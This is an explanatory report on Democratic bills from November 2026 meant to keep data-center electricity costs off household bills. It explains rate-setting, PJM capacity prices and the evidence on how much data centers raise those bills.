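# Democratic proposals to shield households from data-center electricity costs, November 2026

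## What Democrats announced, and how power costs reach a household bill

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services. The biggest sites use hundreds of megawatts (MW), a measure of how much electricity a facility can draw at one moment. A 300 MW site running around the clock uses about as much electricity as 250,000 average American homes. Utilities build lines, substations and sometimes power plants to serve such customers. Other ratepayers (anyone who pays a utility for electricity, here mostly households and small businesses) can end up paying part of the cost. Several prominent Democrats campaigned on the problem in 2026. After the party won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 elections, Democrats said they would introduce bills to address it.

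Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported the plan on November 6, in a story that also ran in Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates told Rozen that the party would introduce bills to shield consumers from rising electricity costs tied to data centers, along with bills on testing advanced AI systems and on the liability of AI companies. Rozen named several members in connection with the AI measures, but only Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate Democratic leader and likely next majority leader, in connection with electricity. Schumer said at an event in Washington on November 5 that protecting consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities for 2027.

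That was a stated intention, announced without bill text. The Reuters account does not indicate which costs data centers would have to cover or how large a facility would have to be for the rules to apply.

### What has appeared since

Party leaders do not appear to have released any text or fuller outline by early December. FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer, Gillibrand outline affordability agenda as Democrats prepare to take Senate control* (2026) reports that Schumer returned to the subject on November 10, saying a law should make data centers pay a fair share of the costs and protect communities, land and water. But he was talking about a permitting bill then before the Senate, so the remark is weak evidence about the party's plans for 2027.

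One new Democratic bill does have a text. Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced it in the first days of December, and it would make a federal permit depend partly on the developer covering its project's generation, transmission and distribution costs, according to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

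The bigger development is that the permitting bill is now law. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) mainly speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and other energy projects, but it also has provisions on who pays for data centers. The Senate passed it 62-33 on November 19, with Schumer and 14 other Democrats in favor (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). The House passed it 249-176 on December 1 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026), and Donald Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Reuters had reported that any of the Democrats' planned bills faced steep odds while Trump is president, but within a month he signed a measure on data-center costs, though as part of a package his own party wanted.

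King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, modeled the version that senators introduced on September 30. They say it explicitly prohibits utilities from charging other customers for data-center costs, and they project that it would lower household electricity bills by $50 to $78 a year in 2040, or roughly $4 to $6.50 a month. That estimate combines the effects of the data-center provisions and of easier permitting, which would let cheaper power plants connect to the grid. The projection looks 14 years ahead and predates the final vote.

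The bills Democrats introduced during 2026 are the best guide to their own plans, though this is an inference, since no leader has said that those bills will come back unchanged. The evidence for it is fairly good. Democrats were already rolling out proposals to keep these costs off households in February, after promises from Microsoft and Google to cover their own power costs had failed to satisfy them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Costs Supply Grist for Democrats’ Affordability Push* (2026). Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, planned to push his data-center energy legislation if the party retook the Senate, according to Siegel's *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (2026). In late September, Schumer attacked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan House bill that would direct states to consider making data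 centers pay, and suggested that Democrats wanted more forceful bills from Heinrich and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, according to Davidson's *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation* (2026).

Interviewed for *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, drew the same inference but said it was too early for sweeping predictions. The inference may not hold. A minority party can write a bill without expecting to pass it, so the 2027 versions may be milder. Sponsors may also drop whatever BAAJA already covers, or they may go further than cost rules. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia told Edwards that Democrats might also tax data centers directly or cut back their tax breaks, and some members want to halt construction altogether.

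### The parts of an electricity bill

All of these proposals work on the same object, a household's monthly bill, which pays for three main things. (Taxes and charges for public programs come on top.)

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who regulates the price |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Power plants, their fuel, and power that the utility buys from others | The federal regulator, for wholesale sales; the state commission, where the household's own utility owns the plants |
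| Transmission | High-voltage lines that carry power over long distances | Mainly the federal regulator; the state commission folds the cost into retail prices |
| Distribution | Local lines, transformers and meters | The state commission |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, meaning sales to a utility or other company that will resell the power. The Federal Power Act of 1935, which established this authority, left retail sales and local distribution to the states. In each state, a utility commission approves the prices that investor-owned utilities charge retail customers. Most city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives set their own prices, and FERC has no authority over rates on most of the Texas grid.

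When FERC approves a wholesale or transmission charge, a state commission generally has to let the utility pass it on in customers' bills. The commission therefore has limited room to protect households from the charge, though it can decide how to divide it among the utility's customers.

A state's control over generation costs depends on how it organized its electricity industry. In much of the Southeast and the West, one utility owns both the power plants and the wires, and the state commission sets a price that covers both. Other states, including Maryland, New Jersey and Illinois, restructured their industries around the end of the 1990s. In those states, the local utility owns mainly wires, and competitive wholesale markets largely determine the price of power.

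Those three states lie wholly or partly in the territory of PJM, which operates the grid and power markets covering 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. In PJM's energy market, power plants sell the electricity they produce hour by hour. Its capacity market is an auction that pays suppliers to be available at times of peak demand, whether or not they run much. PJM forecasts the peak for a future year and adds a safety margin. Suppliers then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted supplier in an area receives the same price, normally set by the most expensive accepted offer. The companies that serve retail customers pay for the capacity in proportion to their customers' demand at the peak, and they pass the cost on.

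### How a state commission sets prices

For the parts of the business that a utility owns, the price starts from a total. The revenue requirement is the amount a utility may collect from its customers in a year:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × value of the utility's investments)

Operating costs include wages and repairs. Depreciation repays the utility for its equipment in yearly installments over the equipment's working life. The last term is the return to investors. The commission sets a percentage that covers interest on the utility's debt and a profit for its shareholders, and applies it to the part of the investment that customers have not yet paid back. A utility's profit therefore grows as it builds more, which gives it a reason to welcome customers who need a lot of new equipment.

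The commission reviews these numbers in a rate case, a proceeding in which consumer advocates and large customers can dispute the utility's request. It then divides the total among rate classes, which are groups of customers, such as households or large loads, with the same prices and terms. A large load is a customer whose demand exceeds a set threshold, such as 20, 50 or 150 MW. The results go into a tariff, the approved document that sets the prices and conditions for each class.

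An example with invented numbers shows how an investment becomes a monthly charge. At peak demand, a utility's 500,000 households draw 1,800 MW and its other customers draw 1,200 MW. The utility spends $100 million on new lines and a substation to serve a new data center that will draw 600 MW. The equipment will last 40 years, so depreciation is $2.5 million a year. The allowed return of 8 percent comes to $8 million in the first year, and upkeep costs $1.5 million. The investment therefore adds $12 million to that year's revenue requirement.

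What a household pays depends on how the commission divides the $12 million.

| How the commission divides the cost | Households' part | Per household, per month |
|---|---|---|
| By share of peak demand, with the data center running | 1,800 of 3,600 MW: $6 million | $1.00 |
| By share of peak demand, if the data center never opens | 1,800 of 3,000 MW: $7.2 million | $1.20 |
| All of it to the data center | Nothing | $0.00 |

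The households' share of the cost also depends on the measure used to divide it. Households use a lot of power on a hot afternoon and much less at night, while a data center draws nearly the same amount all day. If these households average 600 MW over the year, the other customers 800 MW and the data center 600 MW, then dividing the cost in proportion to total electricity use would assign households 30 percent of it, or 60 cents a month each. Neither measure is wrong, and commissions argue over them in every large rate case. An allocation that suited a system of homes, shops and factories may serve households badly once a handful of very large customers join.

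The data center also helps pay for the existing grid, which reduces the share households pay. Suppose the existing transmission system costs $120 million a year. Households would pay 60 percent of that, or $12 a month each, without the data center and 50 percent, or $10, with it. In this example, each household pays $1 more a month for the new equipment and $2 less for the existing system, a net saving of $1. If the new equipment had cost $300 million, with upkeep in proportion, the household would have paid $3 more for it and lost $1 overall. The break-even point is $200 million. A data center can therefore lower or raise a household's grid charges, depending on how much equipment it needs compared with what it contributes.

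### Three routes from a data center to a household bill

Data-center costs reach household bills most visibly through new grid equipment. When a commission spreads the cost of a data center's lines and substations over all customers, households pay part of it, as in the first row of the table above. Cost shifting occurs when one group of customers pays costs that another group caused and gets no matching benefit. The simplest remedy is direct assignment, which charges the whole cost of a piece of equipment to the customer who made it necessary. This is easiest for a line that runs only to the data center. It is harder for upgrades deeper in the network, because the same high-voltage line may serve a data center, relieve congestion for a city and replace towers that were already due for replacement.

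Such upgrades and their costs often cross state borders. Maryland's ratepayer advocate, the official who represents utility customers, complained to FERC that PJM improperly makes ratepayers pay for transmission projects that are driven by data centers and do not benefit those ratepayers. Howland (2026) reported in June that state lawmakers had sided with the advocate (*Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). A month later, advocates from five states objected that a FERC order telling PJM to justify or change its rules for large loads did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

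BAAJA bears on this route most directly. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, written before the bill passed, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) explained that it would require utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay. They estimated that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers this way, $35 billion more than under the earlier policy. Researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, in an analysis quoted by Jones (2026) in *This Is Chuck Schumer’s Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill*, pointed out that regulators can let utilities recover financing costs during construction. Households may then start paying for a line years before it lowers anyone's bill.

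A utility may also be left with unpaid costs if it builds for a data center that opens late, uses half the power it requested, or closes after ten years. The substation in the example takes 40 years to pay off, and over that time customers would owe $100 million in depreciation and $164 million in return on the utility's investment, not counting upkeep. The unpaid cost of equipment built for demand that never came or did not last is called a stranded cost. A commission can make the utility's shareholders absorb it if the decision to build was careless. If the decision looked reasonable at the time, the remaining customers usually pay, as in the table's second row. Direct assignment alone does not prevent this, because the utility cannot collect from a customer that has gone bankrupt or never arrived.

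The same can happen with power plants. In an October filing at FERC about PJM, the Energy Department argued for continuously tracking whether a project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled, which it said could help assign the costs of new generation to the customers responsible for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The suggestion implies that PJM needs better information on whether the demand it plans for will materialize.

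The remaining way data centers can raise household bills is through the price of power, even when no new equipment is needed. A data center adds to demand in the same markets where a household's supplier buys. In the energy market, higher demand brings more expensive plants into use, and the most expensive plant running generally sets the price for everyone. In the capacity market, a higher forecast peak forces PJM to accept more expensive offers, and all buyers in the area pay the higher price. New power plants would bring the price back down, but they take years to build. Until then, households will pay more even if the data center pays its own bill in full.

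Capacity costs can be large compared with the cost of wires. PJM states capacity prices in dollars per megawatt per day, and each household in the example draws 3.6 kilowatts, or 0.0036 MW, at the peak. If the price rises by $100, each household pays an additional 0.0036 × $100 × 365, about $131 a year or $11 a month, compared with $1 a month for its share of the $100 million in new equipment. The $100 increase is again invented, but it shows why a law that deals only with grid equipment could leave most of an increase in place. The Columbia researchers identified this gap in BAAJA. In the passage Jones quoted, they say large computing facilities would pay the added costs of serving them, but households would not be protected from higher wholesale energy and capacity prices, which the researchers call a principal way that data centers raise household bills in restructured markets such as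 PJM's.

Where a single utility owns the power plants, data-center demand affects household bills differently. The utility asks its state commission for permission to build a new plant, and the plant's cost enters the revenue requirement, as the substation's did. Regulators in these states therefore have a say over generation costs that regulators in Maryland or New Jersey mostly lack, but households carry more of the risk that the data center leaves before it has paid for the plant.

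## Measuring what data centers add to household bills

The trade-off in the earlier grid example, between the costs a data center adds and the share it pays, applies to all of a utility's fixed costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so it must collect $100 per MWh to cover those costs. A megawatt-hour is one megawatt drawn for one hour, and an average American home uses about 10 MWh a year. A data center opens and buys 1 million MWh a year, a steady draw of about 114 MW.

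| New cost the data center brings | Total cost | Total sales | Average per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it opens | $1,000 million | 10 million MWh | $100.00 |
| $50 million | $1,050 million | 11 million MWh | $95.45 |
| $100 million | $1,100 million | 11 million MWh | $100.00 |
| $200 million | $1,200 million | 11 million MWh | $109.09 |

A household that uses 10 MWh a year saves about $45 a year if the data center adds $50 million in costs, and pays about $91 more if it adds $200 million. New demand lowers the average price as long as each added MWh costs less to serve than the old average of $100.

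These figures apply only if everyone pays the same price per MWh, which is rarely true. A data center with a discounted contract might add $50 million in costs and pay only $40 million. The other customers would then owe $1,010 million for their 10 million MWh, or $101 per MWh, even though the average price across all customers had fallen. Another data center might add $200 million in costs and pay $210 million. The other customers would then owe $99 per MWh, even though the average had risen. So a study of average prices cannot show whether households gained or lost.

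Past growth is also an uncertain guide because the cost of serving new demand has changed. In *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) point out that utilities in nearly every part of the country now have to meet new demand with new plants and lines, which have become more expensive. Their literature review, from Columbia University's energy policy center with support from Google.org, concludes that growth raises average costs when new supply costs more than the existing average and all customers share the expense.

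### Retail prices across the country

The most widely used figures on retail electricity prices come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, and the consultancy Brattle. The latest version, the laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), came out in July with data through 2025. Before adjusting for inflation, residential prices had risen 33 percent since 2019, commercial prices 26 percent and industrial prices 27 percent, according to Utility Dive (2026). After inflation, the average price for all customers was only 3 percent higher than in 2019, and nearly all of that increase came in 2025, when the price rose 2.6 percent.

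Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes a "mixed and uncertain relationship between load growth and prices." Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, or even declines after inflation. Their explanation, which fits the arithmetic above, is that utilities were spending mainly to replace old equipment, an expense they would have had anyway, and higher sales spread it over more electricity.

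*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in figures from another consultancy, Bates White. Demand grew most in Texas and Virginia, largely because of data centers, and rates there rose least. California and New York had the largest price increases while their demand shrank. The paper also notes that the Berkeley researchers found similar results everywhere except the PJM region.

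These are correlations, and something else may explain part of them. In California, households with rooftop solar panels buy less electricity from the utility, which lowers its sales, and the credits they receive raise other customers' prices by as much as 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a thousandth of an MWh. Sales would fall and prices would rise there even without data centers. A working paper from Georgia Tech, which Beer and colleagues summarize, comes closer to testing whether data centers cause rates to rise. It compares retail rates in a subset of counties before and after the first data center arrived, and finds a small increase on average.

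Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. They work for E3, a consultancy. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, paid for the paper and reviewed it before publication. Two of the results most favorable to data centers come from E3's own earlier studies. One, for Virginia's legislative audit commission, found no past or present cost shift to households or small businesses in the world's largest data-center market. The other, which covered Amazon sites in the territories of four utilities, found that the sites paid an average of $3.4 million more per site than they cost to serve.

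That surplus is small next to a household bill. If a utility with 500,000 households divided the surplus from one site among them, each would save 57 cents a month. The test for a subsidy compares only what a data center pays with what the utility spends to serve it, so it can miss an increase in the market price of power, which the data center pays along with everybody else.

### Other causes of rising bills

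In much of the country, the big increases in electricity prices in recent years have little to do with data centers. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) attributes much of the national trend to large increases in particular areas, and warns that averages hide the differences between areas. The table gives examples from Rivera Rivota and colleagues and from *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability* (Higgins, Baker-Branstetter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

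| Cause | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Florida | $32 a month for a year at Duke Energy, from March 2025 |
| Winter storms | Maine | About $20 a month for an average Central Maine Power household |
| Wildfires | California | About 4 cents per kWh, or 17 percent of what utilities collect |
| Natural gas prices | Nationwide | Average electricity prices up 13 percent by August 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine |

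Aging grid equipment is a slower and broader cause. About 70 percent of the country's power transformers and transmission lines are at least 25 years old, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Annual investment in local distribution grew 160 percent between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, mostly to replace and strengthen lines rather than to reach new areas.

A steep rise in a state's electricity bills is poor evidence by itself of data centers' effect. According to federal figures in McCullough's (2026) PolitiFact fact-check, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, residential prices rose 94 percent in Washington, D.C., and 74 percent in Maryland between March 2021 and March 2026. Both are in the PJM grid region. Prices also rose 73 percent in Maine and 58 percent in New York, which are outside it.

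### Capacity prices in PJM

The best evidence that data centers raise household bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. Each auction sets a price for a June-to-May delivery year. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated how much data centers added to the cost of each recent auction. It compares the actual cost with what it calculates the auction would have cost without any existing or forecast data centers.

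| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Part due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

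The prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which covers the latest auction, held in July. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the data-center part of the three auctions before it at $23.1 billion. Joseph Bowring, the company's president, gave Utility Dive the figure for the latest one, and a total of $29.4 billion for all four, or 46 percent of what they cost. (News stories sometimes give the first estimate as an increase of 174 percent. That compares the $9.3 billion with what the auction would have cost without data centers, while 63 percent is its share of the actual cost.)

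PJM, the governors of its states and federal regulators agreed on a price cap that took effect with the 2026/27 auction. Prices have been at or near the cap ever since, which limits how much any cause can add, so data centers' falling share does not mean that they matter less. PJM estimates that the latest price would have been $554.72 without the cap, and $776.69 in the Chicago area, for a total of $29.7 billion. It cautions that power suppliers might have made different offers without the cap.

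Most of the cost comes from data centers that had not been built but might open in time. Utility Dive reported from the monitor's January analysis that they accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28. Over three auctions, forecast data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion. Customers owe this money whether or not the facilities open on schedule.

Beer and colleagues reached a lower figure for the first big jump, from the 2024/25 auction to the one for 2025/26. They attributed about half of the price increase to growth in demand, primarily from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, power plant retirements and other factors. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The monitor removed every data center, including those that had been running for years, and held everything else constant,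 while Beer and colleagues divided up the change from one year to the next. When supply is tight, removing any one of several causes would lower the price a lot, so the effects measured by removing each cause in turn can add up to more than 100 percent.

Uncertainty about data centers may also hold back new supply, an effect that neither estimate counts. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) found that investors are reluctant to build power plants partly because they cannot tell how much demand there will be, and partly because PJM keeps considering new market rules. In the latest auction, PJM bought only 525 MW from new or expanded plants and fell 6,831 MW short of its target. It held that auction about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left developers little time to respond to high prices.

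### One capacity price increase in dollars a month

The increase from $28.92 to $269.92 took effect in June 2025. The table converts it for two households, one that draws 3.6 kilowatts (0.0036 MW) at peak demand, like the households in the earlier example, and one that draws 2 kilowatts.

| Step | 3.6 kW household | 2 kW household |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase per MW per day ($269.92 − $28.92) | $241.00 | $241.00 |
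| Times the household's peak demand in MW | $0.87 a day | $0.48 a day |
| Times 365 days | $317 a year | $176 a year |
| Divided by 12 | $26.39 a month | $14.66 a month |

The monitor estimates that data centers account for 63 percent of the full capacity charge, which is about $19 a month for the larger household and $10 for the smaller one. Beer and colleagues estimate that data centers account for half of the increase in the charge, or about $13 and $7 a month. Both estimates are many times larger than the surplus of a few cents or dimes that a well-priced data center might return to each household.

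Some households in the region pay less than this. PJM (2026) notes that the auction total is more than customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts and so avoid the auction price. Increases also reach bills gradually where suppliers buy power in stages. The figures apply best to restructured states such as Maryland and New Jersey.

The latest auction will lower capacity charges slightly. The price drops by $8.44 from June 2028, which saves the larger household 92 cents a month. In PJM's simulation, the same household would pay $25 a month more without the cap. The auctions held so far run through May 2029, so high capacity charges will stay on bills for at least two and a half more years unless a new law or rule changes who pays them.

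### Grid connections in seven PJM states

The main estimate of what households pay for grid equipment comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. For its September 2025 policy brief, *Connection Costs*, energy analyst Mike Jacobs reviewed the slides that utilities present to a PJM planning committee before they build local transmission projects. He counted 130 projects from 2024 that served only to connect data centers, at a total cost of $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 of them, at nearly $2 billion, and Ohio had 37, at $1.3 billion. Utilities described the customer as paying for only six of the 130 projects.

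One of the projects serves a single Maryland customer that asked for 300 MW. *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* (Jacobs 2025) traces the project's two parts, at $20.8 million and $14.6 million, from the utility's slides to PJM's regional plan. The expense then becomes part of the utility's general transmission costs, and state regulators receive one combined figure that doesn't identify the customer.

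Two months after the brief, Jacobs (2025), in *Finally, Something Everyone Agrees On*, raised the 2024 total to $4.6 billion and projected another $3.1 billion for 2025. He also counted 102 projects for which utilities had not yet published a cost. At the average of about $42 million each, they would add $4.3 billion.

Customers repay these construction costs over decades, so the total should not be compared directly with a yearly capacity bill. In the earlier example, the return, depreciation and upkeep came to 12 percent of the investment in the first year. At that rate, $4.6 billion of projects would add about $550 million to that year's charges, less than a tenth of the $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers in the latest capacity auction. But the connection costs accumulate as utilities build more each year, and customers keep paying for a power line long after a spike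 in capacity prices has passed.

The total is also a gross figure, because it doesn't subtract the transmission charges that data centers pay. Jacobs doubts that households benefit much from those payments. He cites Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, which said that revenue from data centers lowers rates only for its largest class of customers. A utility can therefore spread connection costs over all its customers, as Jacobs found, even where a data center pays more in total than it costs to serve, as E3 found.

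### Wholesale prices near data centers

Bloomberg News found that wholesale electricity costs had risen by as much as 267 percent between 2020 and 2025 in areas near significant data-center activity, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Power Costs Push Lawmakers to Search for Solutions* (2026) repeated the finding in June. That same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote that electricity bills had risen by as much as 267 percent for people living near large data centers. McCullough rated her statement mostly false.

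Bloomberg compared wholesale prices, which utilities pay to producers, in April 2020 and April 2025 at individual nodes, the points on the grid where the market sets a local price. The 267 percent increase occurred at some of the nodes near data centers. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told McCullough that supply makes up about 30 to 50 percent of a household's bill. Even if supply had been half of the bill in 2020 and its entire cost had risen by 267 percent, the bill would have risen by about 134 percent. Actual increases were smaller. Prices were also unusually low in April 2020, because the pandemic had closed offices and factories and natural gas was very cheap.

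The comparison also doesn't show what data centers caused, since gas prices and congestion on the lines changed over the same five years. A fairer test compares places with and without data centers at the same time. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite data in which local wholesale prices are up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away.

The best national estimate of data centers' effect on wholesale prices comes from *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), by three economists, two of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They modeled more than 3,300 generating units that burn coal, gas or oil. In the model, the cheapest available units meet each region's demand in every hour from 2021 to 2025. The economists ran the model with and without data centers, and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average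 nationwide. The effect was larger in regions with major clusters. It was also larger when supply was tight, because each additional MWh then comes from a much more expensive plant.

A wholesale increase of 2 to 6 percent would raise a household's bill by 0.6 to 3 percent, using Gillingham's range for supply's share of the bill. On a bill of $150, that is between 90 cents and $4.50 a month. The estimate is a range largely because operators do not publish how much power their data centers actually use. The model omits capacity prices and the cost of new lines, and it holds the flow of power between regions fixed. It therefore measures only part of one of the three ways data centers can raise household bills.

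Headlines about total wholesale costs need similar care. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) reported that power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per MWh in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier. The jump in capacity prices, spread over the roughly 800 million MWh that PJM's customers use in a year, comes to about $15 per MWh, or a quarter of the increase. Most of the rest must come from energy prices. Data centers push those up too, but so do higher gas prices and cold weather, and the winter was unusually cold.

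### Forecasts

Projected increases in household bills are larger than any measured so far, and they depend on how many data centers companies build. Kay and colleagues extended their model to 2028 and found that wholesale prices could rise by about 20 percent with moderate construction and 50 percent if developers complete the proposed projects and use them heavily. In the high case, the monthly average wholesale price rises by $10 to $40 per MWh. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay $8 to $33 more a month if its supplier passed on the full increase.

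The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, has publicized a higher figure for PJM. According to its late 2025 press release *Bipartisan Group of State Legislators Urge PJM to Adopt Ratepayer Protections*, bills across the region could rise by $163 billion, or about $70 a month for the average household, if all customers share the cost of serving new data centers. Claire Lang-Ree of NRDC said the estimate covers the period through 2033. The projection assumes 32 gigawatts of new demand and no change to existing rules on who pays.

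For the household that draws 3.6 kilowatts at the peak, adding $70 a month through capacity charges alone would require the capacity price to rise by about $640 per MW per day, nearly twice the current cap. At the cap, that household's entire capacity charge is about $36 a month, including any part not caused by data centers. PJM's cap covers one more auction. The $70 figure does not describe what households in PJM pay today, but it could still prove right as an average if prices soar once the cap ends, or if energy and transmission costs account for much of the increase.

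Maryland's ratepayer advocate estimated in a complaint to FERC that customers in the state will pay $1.6 billion over ten years for transmission projects that mainly serve data centers elsewhere, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026).

In some forecasts, data centers lower household bills. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that each gigawatt of new data-center demand could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent at Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose grid runs at only 45 percent of its capacity. They add that the saving depends on regulators making data centers pay up front for their own grid upgrades. This forecast differs from NRDC's partly because it assumes that much of the existing grid in California has room to spare, while PJM is already short of generating capacity.

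### Why the studies disagree, and how far each one reaches

Much of the apparent conflict comes from timing. The finding that fast-growing states had smaller price increases rests on data from 2019 to 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. In Virginia and Texas, the two standard examples of growth without rising rates, prices rose faster than inflation in 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. One year is too short to establish a new pattern, and other costs rose too, but the 2025 increases are a reason not to rely on the older result when judging a bill for 2027.

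The studies also look at systems in different conditions. A utility with idle plants and half-empty lines can serve a data center for less than its average cost, as in the $50 million case at the start of this section. Where supply has run short, the same data center raises the price for everybody. *Caught in the Current* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, finds that growth in demand goes with lower prices across the country, but that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM.

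On this evidence, the safest national claim is that data centers have raised average wholesale prices by a few percent. No study establishes that they have raised the average American household's bill by a large amount, and the national retail data are as consistent with a small saving as with a small increase. However, comparisons between states miss any increase that reaches every state. Rhodium Group also finds that data centers have contributed to a shortage of grid equipment. That shortage makes transformers more expensive for utilities even in states with no data centers.

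The claim that data centers have added many dollars a month to household bills is well supported in PJM, especially in the states that buy most of their power through its markets. It does not extend to regions without a capacity market, or to places where one utility owns the plants and has spare capacity. The $4.6 billion in connection costs is also a regional figure, because PJM requires utilities to present their local projects in public, while Jacobs says that similar costs in many other states are harder to see. The lack of a national total does little to show whether households elsewhere are paying for connections too.

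## Charging data centers for the grid equipment they need

The cost of connecting a data center is easier to trace to one customer than a rise in market prices is, and most of the 2026 bills start with it. Three Democratic bills differ in how they would handle it. U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's *GRID Savings Act of 2026*, introduced in August, would give FERC a year to write rules for connecting very large customers to the transmission system and charging them for the equipment.

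The *No Harm Data Centers Act* (H.R. 8033, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio, would give FERC sole authority to approve the prices that most utilities charge data centers, starting 90 days after enactment. State commissions largely do that job now. The prices would have to include the full cost of the lines and power plants that data centers make necessary, and utilities could not pass any of that cost on to other customers. Anyone who broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The Federal Power Act's maximum for similar violations is $1 million a day, before inflation adjustments.

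Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Make Data Centers Pay Act on October 14, according to Targeted News Service. Edwards says it could require medium and large data centers to pay the full incremental cost of serving them, meaning all the costs the system would not have without them.

All three bills predate BAAJA, so any new versions would have to fit around its rules on transmission charges.

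### Which facilities a law would cover

The minimum sizes in the 2026 bills range from 20 to 150 MW. The table draws on the two bill texts, PolicyRisk's *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, PolicyRisk's summary of the GRID Act, and a press release from Congressman Gabe Evans's office, *Congressman Gabe Evans Introduces Bipartisan Bill*. The number of homes is based on a site of the minimum size running at full power around the clock.

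| Bill | Sponsors | Minimum size | Homes that use as much | Customers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | 20 MW | 17,000 | Data centers |
| No Harm Data Centers Act | Greg Landsman (D) | Over 50 MW | 42,000 | Data centers |
| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Over 50 MW | 42,000 | Large loads |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, as introduced | Gabe Evans (R), Kathy Castor (D) | 100 MW | 83,000 | Large loads |
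| GRID Savings Act | Martin Heinrich (D) | 150 MW | 125,000 | New or expanded nonresidential loads |

The GRID Act is a separate proposal from Heinrich's, despite the similar name, and would keep new data centers off the grid altogether.

The right threshold depends partly on whether a bill covers only data centers. Heinrich's bill applies to any large nonresidential customer. Its 150 MW minimum excludes many that are not data centers, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*, but a lower minimum would bring in steel mills and chip factories. Landsman defines a data center by the equipment inside it, so his bill can go down to 50 MW without affecting factories. In July, the House committee in charge of the Ratepayer Protection Act likewise narrowed that bill to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center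 energy bill*.

A high threshold also leaves out many data centers that state rules already cover. Latitude Media counted 18 states with a special data-center tariff in effect or approved. The median threshold in those tariffs was 50 MW and the highest was 100 MW. A 120 MW data center would therefore meet the size threshold in every one of those tariffs but not the one in Heinrich's bill.

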